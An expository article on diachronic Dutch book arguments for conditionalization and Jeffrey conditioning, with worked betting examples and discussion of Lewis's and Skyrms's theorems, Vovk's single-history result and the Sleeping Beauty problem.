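# Diachronic Dutch books and the incoherence of belief updating

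## Credences, fair bets and rules for changing one's mind

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money in every possible outcome, even though the person considers the price of each bet fair. In a diachronic Dutch book, the person makes some of the bets before learning something and the rest afterwards, and the bookmaker who offers them has a plan for the whole series before the first bet. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used such plans to argue about how people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Many have concluded that the only rational way is to follow a rule called conditionalization, because a bookmaker can construct a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who intends to follow a different rule.

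This argument extends an older one about the beliefs a person has at a single time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the older argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". *La prévision* (1937), by the mathematician de Finetti, gave it a much larger role and supplied the vocabulary still in use.

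### Degrees of belief as prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that the home team will win thinks a win somewhat more likely than not. The theory gives this number a practical meaning by tying it to betting. In an example from the philosopher Hajek, a credence of ½ that a coin will land heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

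The fair price of a bet is the price at which an agent would take either side of it, as buyer or as seller. ("Agent" covers anyone or anything that has credences.) For a bet that pays 1 if a proposition H is true and nothing otherwise, the standard assumption is that the agent's fair price equals her credence in H. Bets can be larger or smaller than that, so a bet also has a stake S, the amount the buyer collects if H is true. If q is the price per unit of stake, then

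payoff to the buyer = S × (I(H) − q),

where I(H) is 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false. With a stake of 10 and a price of 0.6, the buyer pays 6, ends up 4 ahead if the home team wins and loses the 6 if it does not. The seller's payoff is the same with the sign reversed, which means that a negative S can stand for a sale.

The price is called fair because of the bet's expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If her credence in H is c and her credence that H is false is 1 − c, the expected payoff is S × (c − q). This is zero exactly when the price equals her credence in H, so at that price she has no reason to prefer one side of the bet to the other.

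Real people depart from this picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus. He might take either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but sensibly refuse to take both. De Finetti wanted to keep stakes low to avoid such problems, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with very small sums. The usual remedy is to stipulate an agent who cares only about the payoffs and values each unit equally.

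### A sure loss at a single time

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that the home team will win (H) and a credence of 0.5 that it will not (not-H). A bookmaker sells her a bet on each proposition, with a stake of 1, at her fair price. She pays 1.10 in total. Exactly one bet wins, so she gets 1 back.

| | Home team wins | Home team does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
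| Bet on not-H, bought for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two prices to make this profit. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, he would have bought both bets from her for 0.90 and collected 1. The loss grows with the stakes, so the figure of 0.10 means little as a measure until we fix the total amount bet.

The expected-value calculation above gave not-H a weight of 1 − c, which for this agent would be 0.4, but her actual credence in not-H is 0.5. If she evaluates the bet on H with her actual credences, she gets 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.06, and the price no longer looks fair to her. The philosopher Brian Hedden drew attention to this problem in 2013, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The premise that credences are fair prices already assumes part of what the argument is supposed to establish. This weakens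 a Dutch book argument for the laws of probability. It is less of a problem for an argument about belief change, because the parties to that dispute normally agree that credences should obey those laws at each moment and disagree about how credences should change over time.

The laws in question are that no credence is negative, that a tautology has credence 1, and that the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. A bookmaker can exploit an agent who violates any of them. An agent with a negative price for a bet will pay someone to take it, and she may then have to pay out on it as well. If she prices a bet on a tautology at 0.9, the bookmaker can buy it from her for 0.9 and is certain to collect 1. She violates the addition law if her credences are 0.6 in a home win, 0.2 in a draw and 0.7 in "a home win or a draw". The bookmaker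 then sells her the two separate bets for a total of 0.8 and buys the combined one from her for 0.7. She owes on the combined bet whatever she collects on the separate ones, so she loses 0.1 whatever the result.

These recipes prove one direction of de Finetti's theorem, that for any set of credences that breaks the axioms there is a Dutch book. Conversely, if an agent's credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at her prices guarantees her a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. When her credences obey the axioms, some probability function agrees with all of her prices. Under that function each of her bets has an expected payoff of zero, so any finite collection of them does too. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected payoff, so no such collection can exist.

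The argument needs the converse theorem because if people who obeyed the axioms were just as open to sure losses as people who broke them, a wish to avoid such losses would be no reason to obey. But the theorem covers only bets at the prices an agent has at one time, which matters for belief change. It does not guarantee that someone whose prices obey the axioms on Friday and again on Saturday will avoid a sure loss if they trade on both days.

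De Finetti called credences coherent when no Dutch book against them exists. By the theorem, this is equivalent to saying that a single probability function could have produced them all, which is the sense of "coherent" used here. He identified degrees of belief with the prices at which a person would bet. Many commentators have taken this as a behaviourist definition, on which a credence is a disposition to bet, though *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* disputes that reading. Ramsey thought of the laws of probability as laws of consistency for partial belief, and he objected that the choices of a person who broke them would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, values a certain payment of 1 at 1, but values it at 1.10 when it comes as a pair of tickets. Both men regarded the sure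 loss as a sign of inconsistency, and Ramsey saw the bookmaker's profit as a consequence of a fault that was already there.

### Conditional bets

Suppose the agent repairs her credences, so that on Friday she has credence 0.6 in a home win and 0.4 in any other result. Let E be the proposition that it rains on Saturday. Her credence is 0.2 in "rain and a win", 0.3 in "rain and no win", 0.4 in "dry and a win" and 0.1 in "dry and no win". These sum to 1, and her credence in E is 0.5.

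Her conditional credence in H given E is how strongly she believes H on the supposition that E is true. The usual formula for it is

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

provided that P(E) is above zero. For a home win given rain this comes to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and for a home win given a dry day to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The team plays badly in the wet, in her opinion.

In a conditional bet on H given E, the seller refunds the price if E is false. If E is true, the bet pays 1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. The buyer's payoff is therefore S × I(E) × (I(H) − q). Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, define the conditional credence in H given E as the fair price of this bet. They then derive the ratio formula as a theorem, whereas most textbooks stipulate it.

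A bookmaker can exploit a mispriced conditional bet without waiting for any news. Suppose the agent's fair price for the conditional bet on a win given rain were 0.5 instead of 0.4. She would pay 0.5 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and the team wins, nothing if it rains and the team does not win, and 0.5 if it stays dry. Two ordinary bets give the same returns: one on "rain and a win" with a stake of 1, which she prices at 0.2, and one on "dry" with a stake of 0.5, which she prices at 0.25. The bookmaker sells her the conditional bet for 0.50 and buys the two ordinary bets from her for 0.45. The returns cancel whatever happens, so she loses 0.05. The only price q that avoids a sure loss satisfies q = P(H and E) + q × P(not-E), which rearranges to the ratio formula.

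### Hacking's gap

On Saturday morning it rains. What should the agent's credence in a home win be now?

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking observed that nothing in the argument so far supports moving from a credence of 0.4 in a win given rain to a credence of 0.4 in a win after learning that it is raining, although almost everyone does so at first. Fuchs and Schack explain that her conditional credence describes only which tickets she regarded as fair on Friday, before she knew anything about the weather, and does not constrain which tickets she will regard as fair on Saturday. Suppose she sees the rain on Saturday and her credence in a home win is 0.7. She is coherent as long as her credence in the team not winning is 0.3 and the rest of her Saturday credences fit together in the same way. She was also coherent on Friday, so a bookmaker who deals with her on only one of the two days cannot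 guarantee her a loss. Skyrms likewise notes that the classical arguments in general leave open how a person should move from one coherent set of credences to another.

Ordinary language hides this gap because "the probability of a win given rain" can mean either Friday's price for a conditional bet or Saturday's price for a plain bet made in the rain. These prices can differ even though the rain has turned Friday's conditional ticket into a plain ticket on a win, with no chance of a refund. The agent may have changed her mind since Friday about what that ticket is worth.

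Once she is certain of rain, the axioms require her credence in a win to equal her *new* conditional credence in a win given rain. Deriving 0.4 also requires the premise that this new conditional credence is the same as her old one. The axioms do not include that premise, and no bet at a single time can enforce it.

The premise is also not obviously true of every reasonable person. Fuchs and Schack imagine a physicist who measures the polarization of photons from a device he built himself and records each result as a zero or a one. His prior credences treat the order of the results as irrelevant. After 4,000 trials he has about 2,000 of each, so by his old conditional credences the next result is about equally likely to be a zero or a one. Then he notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he now wants to bet at 0.99 that the next result will match the next digit.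 One can reply that he should have given some small credence to a prank from the start, in which case his old conditional credences would have led him to much the same place. Perhaps he should have, but the axioms did not require it and he did not do it, so the question of what he ought to believe now remains.

Conditionalization therefore needs an argument of its own. An updating rule is a function from what an agent might learn to the credences she would then have. The football agent might learn that it rains or that it does not, and a rule has an entry for each. Conditionalization is the updating rule on which the new credence in H after learning exactly E equals the old credence in H given E. Its entries for a home win are 0.4 if it rains and 0.8 if it does not. E must include everything she learns, so if she learns both that it is raining and that the best striker is injured, her new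 credence in a win is her old credence given both facts. Another agent might have a rule with the entries 0.7 and 0.8, or might plan to stay at 0.6 whatever the weather. All of these rules lead to coherent credences on Saturday.

Losing money through a change of mind is not in itself a sign of a bad updating rule. Fuchs and Schack describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, which he thinks is a fair price. The next day he takes a different view of the market and sells them at $18, which he now thinks is fair, losing $1,000. He has done nothing irrational, since he is only cutting his losses. But if he had been certain on the first day that he would regard $18 as the fair price on the second, buying at $20 would have been foolish, assuming, as Fuchs and Schack do, that a dollar is worth the same to him on both days.

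An agent with an updating rule is somewhere between these two investors. On Friday she does not know what price she will put on a home win the next day, because she does not know whether it will rain, but she does know what the price will be if it rains. The philosopher David Lewis devised a series of bets, some for Friday and some for Saturday, that was meant to use this knowledge to guarantee a loss for anyone whose rule departs from conditionalization. Can bets spread over time do this, and if so, is the loss a reason to conditionalize?

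## How a diachronic Dutch book is built

A series of bets spread over two days can guarantee this loss, provided the agent has settled on her rule before the first bet. Lewis recalls in *Why conditionalize?* (1999) that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was well known but could not find it in print, so he had to reconstruct it. It first appeared in a journal in Paul Teller's *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), where Teller credits it entirely to Lewis.

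### The bets, one by one

In a new match, H is again the proposition that the home team wins, and E is now the proposition that its injured striker is fit to play. On Friday the agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E. The club will announce on Saturday morning whether the striker is fit. The agent distrusts good news and plans to adopt credence 0.5 in H if she learns E, whereas conditionalization would make it 0.6.

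The bookmaker knows these three numbers. On Friday he sells her two bets:

1. A conditional bet on H given E, with a stake of 1, for 0.60. He will refund the 0.60 if the striker is not fit.
2. A side bet on E, which pays 0.10 if the striker is fit and costs 0.05.

Both prices are fair by her credences, since her conditional credence in H given E is 0.6 and a 0.5 chance of winning 0.10 is worth 0.05. She has now paid 0.65 in total.

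If the club announces that the striker is not fit, she gets her 0.60 back, the side bet pays nothing, and she has lost 0.05. If he is fit, the side bet pays her 0.10 and her conditional ticket becomes a plain ticket on a home win. Her credence in a win is now 0.5, so she considers 0.50 a fair price and sells the ticket back to the bookmaker for that amount. She has received 0.60 against the 0.65 she paid, so she has lost 0.05 whatever the result of the match.

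| | Fit, home win | Fit, no home win | Not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: conditional bet on H given E, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Friday: side bet on E, bought for 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Saturday: bet on H, sold for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no bet |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same book with two unconditional bets in place of the conditional one. In this example, each would cost her 0.30. An agent who has never thought about conditional bets is therefore just as vulnerable to the book.

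Hacking saw nothing inconsistent in a price of 0.60 on Friday and a different price on Saturday. But the agent's plan gives her two prices on Friday for the same arrangement. In *Coherence*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that a bookmaker who knows her rule can make a bet on H conditional on E with her in two ways. He can make the conditional bet now, at her current price of 0.60, or he can set money aside and, if E turns out to be true, make a plain bet on H at the price of 0.50 that her plan has already fixed. He sells to her at the higher price and buys from her at the lower one.

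### The size of the loss

Let c be the agent's Friday credence in H given E, r the credence in H that she plans to have after learning E, and p her Friday credence in E. Suppose that r is lower than c. The conditional bet and its resale together lose her c − r if E is true and nothing if E is false. A side bet on E with stake s costs s × p, so with it her losses become

loss if E is true = (c − r) − s × (1 − p)

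loss if E is false = s × p.

These are equal when s = c − r. The loss is then the same either way:

guaranteed loss = (c − r) × p.

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bookmaker could choose any side stake between 0 and 0.2 and still leave the agent worse off in both cases, though by different amounts.

By her Friday credences, the conditional bet followed by the resale has an expected value of −0.05, because she gives credence 0.5 to losing 0.10. The side bet has an expected value of zero, so it doesn't add to the expected loss but only makes it certain. She could have calculated on Friday, from her own credences, that her plan would lose 0.05.

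The formula also shows that a large departure from conditionalization can lead to only a small loss if her credence in E is low. If that credence were 0.01, the same gap of 0.1 would lose her 0.001 on a stake of 1.

If the agent plans a credence that is too high, say 0.7, the bookmaker reverses the main trade. On Friday he buys the conditional bet from her for 0.60, and if the striker is fit he sells her a plain bet on a win for 0.70. She loses 0.10 on the main trade if the striker is fit. She still pays 0.05 for a side bet worth 0.10 if E is true, because that is still the case in which she loses on the main trade. Her total loss is again 0.05. If there are more than two possible pieces of news, the bookmaker picks one for which her rule departs from conditionalization, calls it E, and treats all the others together as not-E.

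### A sure loss and a risk of loss

Without the side bet, the agent would lose 0.10 if the striker is fit and break even if he is not. Lewis described this weaker predicament as "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain". Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, calls bets a "weak Dutch book" if the agent has positive credence that she will lose money on them and zero credence that she will gain any. Here, "Dutch book" without a qualifier means a strong Dutch book, in which she loses money in every outcome.

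In Lewis's setting, both kinds of book exist against the same agents, because a fair side bet on E moves part of an agent's loss to the outcomes in which she would otherwise have broken even. This stops working when her credence in E is zero, because the fair price of the side bet is then also zero and the bookmaker collects nothing from it if E is false.

Rescorla calls bets with a possible loss and no possible gain a "semi-Dutch book", even if the agent's credence in the loss is zero. Suppose an agent has credence 0 that a dart will land on one exact point of a board. She will pay 1 for a ticket that returns 1 if the dart lands anywhere else. She cannot gain and could conceivably lose, but she is certain that she will not lose. Rescorla sees nothing irrational in accepting such a bet, and only the other two cases matter for the argument about updating.

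### Why no bookmaker can do this to a conditionalizer

Skyrms proved the converse theorem in 1987. If an agent's credences obey the axioms and she plans to conditionalize on whichever piece of news she gets, no combination of bets on the two days guarantees her a loss.

The proof compares how the agent values Saturday's bets on the two days. Let X be her total payoff from the bets she accepts on Friday. The possible pieces of news are E₁, E₂ and so on, and Yᵢ is her total payoff from the bets she accepts on Saturday if she learns Eᵢ. By her Friday credences, the expected payoff of the whole series is

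expected value of X + the sum over i of P(Eᵢ) × (expected value of Yᵢ given Eᵢ).

The expected value of X is at least zero, or she would have refused Friday's bets. If she conditionalizes, her Saturday credences after learning Eᵢ are her Friday credences conditional on Eᵢ, so the expected value of Yᵢ given Eᵢ is the same on both days. She accepts Saturday's bets only if this value is at least zero. The whole series therefore has an expected payoff of at least zero, so it cannot lose money in every outcome.

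The two computations differ for the agent who plans to move to 0.5. On Saturday she thinks that 0.50 is a fair price for the ticket. On Friday she thinks that if the striker is fit, the ticket will be worth 0.60, so selling it for 0.50 loses her 0.10. Multiplying that loss by her credence of 0.5 in E gives the missing 0.05. If she planned to move to 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would have to pay 0.60 for the ticket and would be left with only a side bet that he might lose.

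The same calculation rules out weak Dutch books, since bets with a positive credence of loss and zero credence of gain would also have a negative expected payoff. Rescorla proves this stronger form of the converse, and his proof allows the bookmaker to hear the news before deciding what to offer on Saturday.

The case for conditionalization depends on this theorem as much as on Lewis's, just as the case for the axioms depends on the theorem of Kemeny and Lehman. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* uses both theorems as premises. Together they show that when exactly one of the possible pieces of news will turn out to be true, conditionalization is the only updating rule that does not allow a diachronic Dutch book. Gallow also needs two premises that no theorem proves, that ideally rational agents follow some updating rule and that no bookmaker can make a diachronic Dutch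 book against an ideally rational agent. Someone can accept all the mathematics and still reject the second premise.

Lewis's theorem requires a positive credence in each possible piece of news, because the ratio P(H and E) / P(E) is otherwise undefined. This excludes many ordinary measurements. For example, an agent who is about to learn the exact temperature at kick-off may have credence zero in every single value. Rescorla extends both theorems to such cases with a condition on averages. For any range of temperatures G to which she gives positive credence, P(G) times the average of her planned credences in H over that range, weighted by her present credences about the temperature, must equal P(H and G). If her plan violates this for some H and some range, there is a strong Dutch book against her, and if it never does, there is not even a weak one. She can still change her plan at one exact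 temperature without violating the condition. In the striker example, the condition reduces to r × P(E) = P(H and E). The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.30, and the difference is again her loss.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Observation often leaves people less than certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a piece of cloth seen by candlelight, which may make an observer more confident that it is green without settling the colour. He proposed a more general rule, which he named probability kinematics and which many now call Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose that an experience changes the agent's credences in E and not-E directly and affects her other credences only through these. Her new credence in H should then be

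new P(H) = old P(H given E) × new P(E) + old P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E).

Suppose her credence in a win is 0.6 given that the striker is fit and 0.3 given that he is not. On Friday evening she sees him in poor light, apparently running freely, and her credence that he is fit rises from 0.5 to 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence in a win rises from 0.45 to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54. If her credence that he is fit had risen to 1, the rule would have given 0.6, as conditionalization does.

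The axioms require her new credence in H to equal an average of this kind, but calculated with her *new* conditional credences instead of the old ones. Jeffrey's rule is therefore equivalent to keeping her conditional credences given E and given not-E unchanged. A coherent agent can violate the rule only by changing at least one of them, and a bookmaker can exploit that change.

Brad Armendt constructed the bets in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980). In his simplest case, the agent's rule lowers her credence in H given E, say from 0.6 to 0.5, whatever happens to her credence in E. The bookmaker sells her the conditional bet for 0.60 before she sees the striker and buys it back for 0.50 afterwards. If the striker is not fit, both sides return the money. If he is fit, she has lost 0.10. Armendt adds a side bet on E with half the stake that Lewis's formula would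 give. It costs 0.025 and pays 0.05 if the striker is fit, so her total loss is 0.075 if he is fit and 0.025 if he is not. She may still be unsure of E when she makes the second trade, but someone must eventually establish whether E is true so that the bets can be settled.

A less regular rule is harder to exploit. Suppose that the agent plans to hold 0.5 in H given E if the glimpse lowers her credence in E, and 0.7 if the glimpse raises it. Beforehand, the bookmaker cannot tell whether he should sell or buy. Armendt's answer is a narrower conditional bet, which stands only if E is true *and* her credence in E has fallen. If it does fall, the bookmaker buys back an ordinary conditional bet on H given E at the lower price. For this to work, the narrower bet must also have a fair price of 0.6 at the start, which means that

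P(H given E, and that her credence in E falls) = P(H given E).

In other words, once she takes E as given, information about how confident she will be in E must not change her credence in H. Armendt thinks this is plausible for most propositions. If a coin is fair, for example, its chance of landing heads on the tenth toss is ½, however confident someone was in its fairness after nine. The condition fails if H is about her future credences or something correlated with them, and she can then depart from Jeffrey's rule without giving the bookmaker a way to exploit her.

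Skyrms added a third stage to argue for Jeffrey's rule without using credences about one's own future credences. An agent has credences about the colour and flavour of a jellybean, revises them after seeing it in dim light, and revises them again when someone announces its true colour. Skyrms requires her final credences to depend only on her initial ones and the announced colour. This ensures that she only looked at the bean in the dim light and did not taste it. Suppose the colour is red. Lewis's argument, applied to the whole period, requires her final credence in cherry flavour to equal her initial credence in cherry given red. Applied to the last step alone, it requires the same final credence to equal her dim-light credence in cherry given red. The two conditional credences must therefore be equal, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

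Skyrms also reports a converse, that an agent who plans to follow Jeffrey's rule in the jellybean game is safe from a Dutch book if her strategy allows the dim light to leave her with any distribution of credences that gives every colour more than zero. One could also try to reduce the problem to ordinary conditionalization by supposing that the agent learns for certain that her credence in red is now 0.8. Skyrms acknowledges that this solves a slightly different problem, since Jeffrey's point was that she may learn nothing for certain.

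### What the construction assumes

Lewis's theorem and its converse concern an idealized agent in a closely specified situation. The conditions are as follows.

- **The possible lessons form a partition.** Before Saturday there is a list of propositions that the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. In the basic version she gives each of them a credence above zero. Where the possible lessons overlap, Gallow shows, a bookmaker can make a book even against a conditionalizer.
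- **She learns exactly one of them and becomes certain of it.** She learns nothing else, and the bookmaker gets the same news at the same time. If the club might fail to make its announcement, the loss in the example is no longer guaranteed. She might keep her ticket instead of selling it for 0.50, and a fit striker and a home win would put her 0.45 ahead.
- **She fixes her rule in advance.** She has the rule before the first bet, she will follow it, and the bookmaker knows what it is. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* makes the point that choosing new credences after the news, by whatever method, does not expose anyone to a book.
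- **She accepts each fair bet as it comes.** She judges Friday's bets by her Friday credences and Saturday's by her Saturday credences, and does not refuse a bet because of others that she has made or expects to make.
- **Only the payoffs matter to her.** She values each unit of money equally and equally on both days, she has no aversion to risk, and her taking a bet on H does not affect whether H is true.
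- **Her credences are coherent on each day.** They also cover the same propositions on both days, so she neither forgets any nor thinks of new ones.
- **The number of bets is finite.** The converse theorem needs this, because an infinite set of bets can guarantee a loss even if each one is favourable.

The Jeffrey version replaces certainty with a shift of credence over a known partition and, in Armendt's harder cases, adds the independence condition.

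The argument works even if the agent declines fair bets, to which she is indifferent, because the bookmaker can offer her better prices. In the striker example he could sell her the conditional bet for 0.59 and the side bet for 0.04, and buy the ticket back for 0.51. Each bet looks profitable to her when he offers it, yet she loses 0.02 if the striker is fit and 0.04 if he is not. Rescorla proves that a Dutch book made of such profitable-looking bets exists against every agent who violates his version of conditionalization.

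Better prices do not help the bookmaker if the agent considers the whole series of bets in advance. Patrick Maher objected in 1992 that she would foresee the Dutch book and refuse the first bet. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) discusses this objection.

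## What the bookmaker must know and be able to compute

The bookmaker who took 0.05 from the agent with the injured striker needed to know on Friday that she would move to 0.5 if the striker was fit. Suppose another agent has the same Friday credences, 0.5 that the striker is fit (E) and 0.6 in a home win given that he is (H given E), but has not decided what she will think on Saturday. The bookmaker sells her the same two bets and hopes that her credence in a win will fall. If the striker is fit and her credence rises to 0.7, he has to buy back for 0.70 the ticket he sold for 0.60, and he also owes her on the side bet, so she finishes 0.15 ahead. If he reverses the ticket trades and her credence falls to 0.5, she again finishes 0.15 ahead. Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends on what the bookmaker knows as well as on the agent.

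### Agents without a rule

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that Lewis's bets guarantee a profit only from an agent who has committed beforehand to a particular departure from conditionalization.

The commitment can be weaker than a firm plan. Suppose the agent has credence 0.8 that she will move to 0.5 if the striker is fit, and thinks that whether she does so has no bearing on the match. Let F be the proposition that the striker is fit and the agent moves to 0.5. Her credence in F is 0.4. The bookmaker attaches both of Friday's bets to F instead of E. He sells her the conditional bet on H given F for 0.60 and, for 0.04, a side bet that pays 0.10 if F is true. If F is false, she gets the 0.60 back and loses the 0.04. If F is true, she gains 0.06 on the side bet and loses 0.10 when she sells her ticket for 0.50. She loses 0.04 either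 way. But this book works only if she has a definite credence about her own future credence, and the encyclopedia points out that the argument doesn't require her to have one.

Some philosophers reject conditionalization as a general norm. According to the encyclopedia, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos, in *Against conditionalization* (1990), are among those who rightly complain that it demands an unreasonable rigidity of belief. It is rigid because it never allows credences conditional on the evidence to change. The physicist who recognised the digits of π in his data changed his conditional credences, and it is hard to see why he should not have.

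On Friday, two agents each have credence 0.6 in H given E. On Saturday, after learning E, each has credence 0.5 in H. One agent planned this change, and the other, who had no update rule, did not. The bookmaker can exploit only the planner. To anyone who thinks the change itself is the mistake, having no rule looks like an evasion rather than a defence, since both agents made the same change.

However, the planner's loss never depended on the change. If the striker turns out to be unfit, she still loses 0.05, although she never applies the part of her rule that conflicts with her conditional credence. The bookmaker exploits the two prices she already has on Friday, 0.6 from her conditional credence and 0.5 from her rule. An agent with no rule has only the first price, so the charge that Lewis's bets support does not apply to her. Showing that her new credence is sensible would take another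 argument.

This position is also awkward to maintain. She cannot work out on Friday what the club's announcement is worth to her, because that depends on what she would believe and do after hearing it. And if she notices over the years that she tends to mark down good news, she may form a definite credence that she will do it again, which is all the bets on F require.

### What a single history can show

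Without an announcement, a bookmaker can only watch how the agent's credences change. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2024) proves that one such record can never establish a violation, provided the agent has not ruled anything out.

In Vovk's set-up, a forecaster faces a fixed number of observations, each with finitely many possible outcomes, such as wet or dry on each of the next thirty days. Before each observation, he announces a probability for every possible sequence of the outcomes still to come. These probabilities must all be above zero, but he can change them between observations however he likes. The proposition is that, whatever he announces and whatever happens, some finite probability model gives the whole history a positive probability and makes every announcement the correct conditional probability given the information available at the time.

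The proof adds information that the record does not contain. This is less artificial than it sounds, because a real weather forecaster also learns much more by the second morning than whether it rained on the first day. Reports have come in from stations around the world, and nobody could have listed all the possible reports in advance. Vovk quotes the statistician Michael Goldstein making the same point about a doctor who examines a patient.

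Applied to the football agent, the proof goes as follows. She had credence 0.6 in a win given a fit striker, she learned that he was fit, and she now has credence 0.5 in a win. Split the cases in which he is fit into those in which she also sees him limp slightly and those in which she does not. Let her Friday credence in the limp, given that he is fit, be 0.2. Let her credence in a win be 0.5 given "fit and limping" and 0.625 given "fit and not limping". The average is

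0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.6,

which matches her Friday conditional credence. On this model she saw the limp and conditionalized perfectly. Had she moved to 0.99 instead, the same split would work with 0.5025 in the other branch. If the required number ever falls outside the range from 0 to 1, a smaller probability for the extra observation brings it back. For a longer history, Vovk repeats the split inside the branch that actually occurred, once for each further observation.

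The requirement that no probability is zero matters here. If the agent had been certain on Friday of a win given a fit striker, no average of probabilities that included 0.5 could equal 1, so no hidden observation could explain her change of mind. But unless an agent abandons a certainty, any sequence of credences is consistent with conditionalizing on something.

This does not contradict Lewis's theorem, because his bookmaker knows more than the history. Suppose one rule moves the agent to 0.5 if the striker is fit and limping and to 0.625 if he is fit and not limping, while a second rule moves her to 0.5 in both cases. Only the second violates conditionalization. If the striker limps, both rules produce the same credences on both days, so the bookmaker can tell them apart only if he knows what she would have believed had the striker not been limping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy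 credits Gallow with the related observation that the usual statement of conditionalization mentions only the old credences and the evidence actually received, whereas a plan for exploiting someone who violates it has to cover the evidence she might have received instead.

A long history of forecasts can still be strong evidence of incoherent updating without being proof. Vovk describes a test in which a bookmaker starts with a capital of 1, trades with the forecaster at whatever prices the forecaster announces, and must never go into debt. Suppose the forecaster's probability that it will rain on the last day of the month keeps moving between 0.4 and 0.6. Each time, the bookmaker spends all his capital on rain tickets at 0.40 and sells them at 0.60, which multiplies his capital by 1.5. After ten such rounds he has about 58. If the forecasts had been conditional probabilities from some model,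 his expected capital under that model would have stayed at 1, and the probability of ever reaching 58 would have been at most 1 in 58.

The forecaster can reply that contradictory weather reports kept arriving, and nobody can prove him wrong. But he has to admit that, by his own probabilities, something unlikely happened. The bookmaker took a small risk of losing his initial capital of 1. This risk distinguishes a statistical test of an unknown rule from a Dutch book against a known one.

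### When the bookmaker knows more than the agent

A bookmaker who has seen tomorrow's result can win money from anybody, and his winning doesn't show any fault in the people who lose. The same is true of a bookmaker with private knowledge about the agent. Suppose she sincerely expects to conditionalize, but her brother has watched her for years and knows that good news always leaves her credence 0.1 lower than conditionalizing would. He can sell her Lewis's two bets on Friday and buy the ticket back cheaply on Saturday. She is then certain to lose 0.05, even though her Friday credences are consistent and she is wrong only about how she will update.

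The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that before we draw conclusions from an agent's loss, we should ask what the bookmaker had to know to bring it about. If the agent breaks the axioms of probability, the bookmaker needs to know only her credences. Against some other agents, the bookmaker may need information that they lack, for instance because they have forgotten it.

Hitchcock's own example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer (2015) describes in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday someone puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday's awakening. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. Halfers say her credence in heads should then be ½, because she was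 bound to wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say it should be ⅓, because only a third of the possible awakenings follow heads.

A bookmaker who knows the day can easily exploit her. On Sunday he sells her a bet that pays 10 on tails, for 5. He offers nothing on Monday. If she wakes on Tuesday, he sells her a bet that pays 20 on heads, for 10, which a halfer considers fair. But she wakes on Tuesday only after tails, so the second bet cannot win. If the coin lands heads, she loses 5 on the first bet. If it lands tails, she wins 5 on the first bet and loses 10 on the second. With slightly smaller sums he can do the same to a thirder. He can do it to anyone who wakes with any credence in heads, provided she does not know that he trades only on Tuesdays. Since the book works against halfers and thirders alike, we cannot use it to show that one answer is better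 than the other.

In Hitchcock's Dutch book, the bookmaker makes the same offer at every awakening, so he does not need to know what day it is.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: bet that pays 30 on tails, bought for 15 | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: bet that pays 20 on heads, bought for 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: the same bet again, bought for 10 | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A thirder values the second bet at 6.67 and refuses to pay 10 for it. A halfer buys it each time and loses 5 whatever happens. Since the bookmaker has no advantage over her, her loss looks like evidence against her credence of ½.

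It may not be, because whether she buys does not depend on her credence alone. According to Conitzer, Kai Draper and Joel Pust noted in 2008 that a halfer can escape if she accepts evidential decision theory, on which a person values an act by what she would expect to happen given that she performs it. If such a halfer buys the bet now, she expects to buy it at every awakening. She would then gain 10 after heads and lose 20 after tails. With credence ½ in each, she expects to lose 5, so she declines. A halfer who accepts causal decision theory, on which a person counts only what the present act brings about, cannot escape this way.

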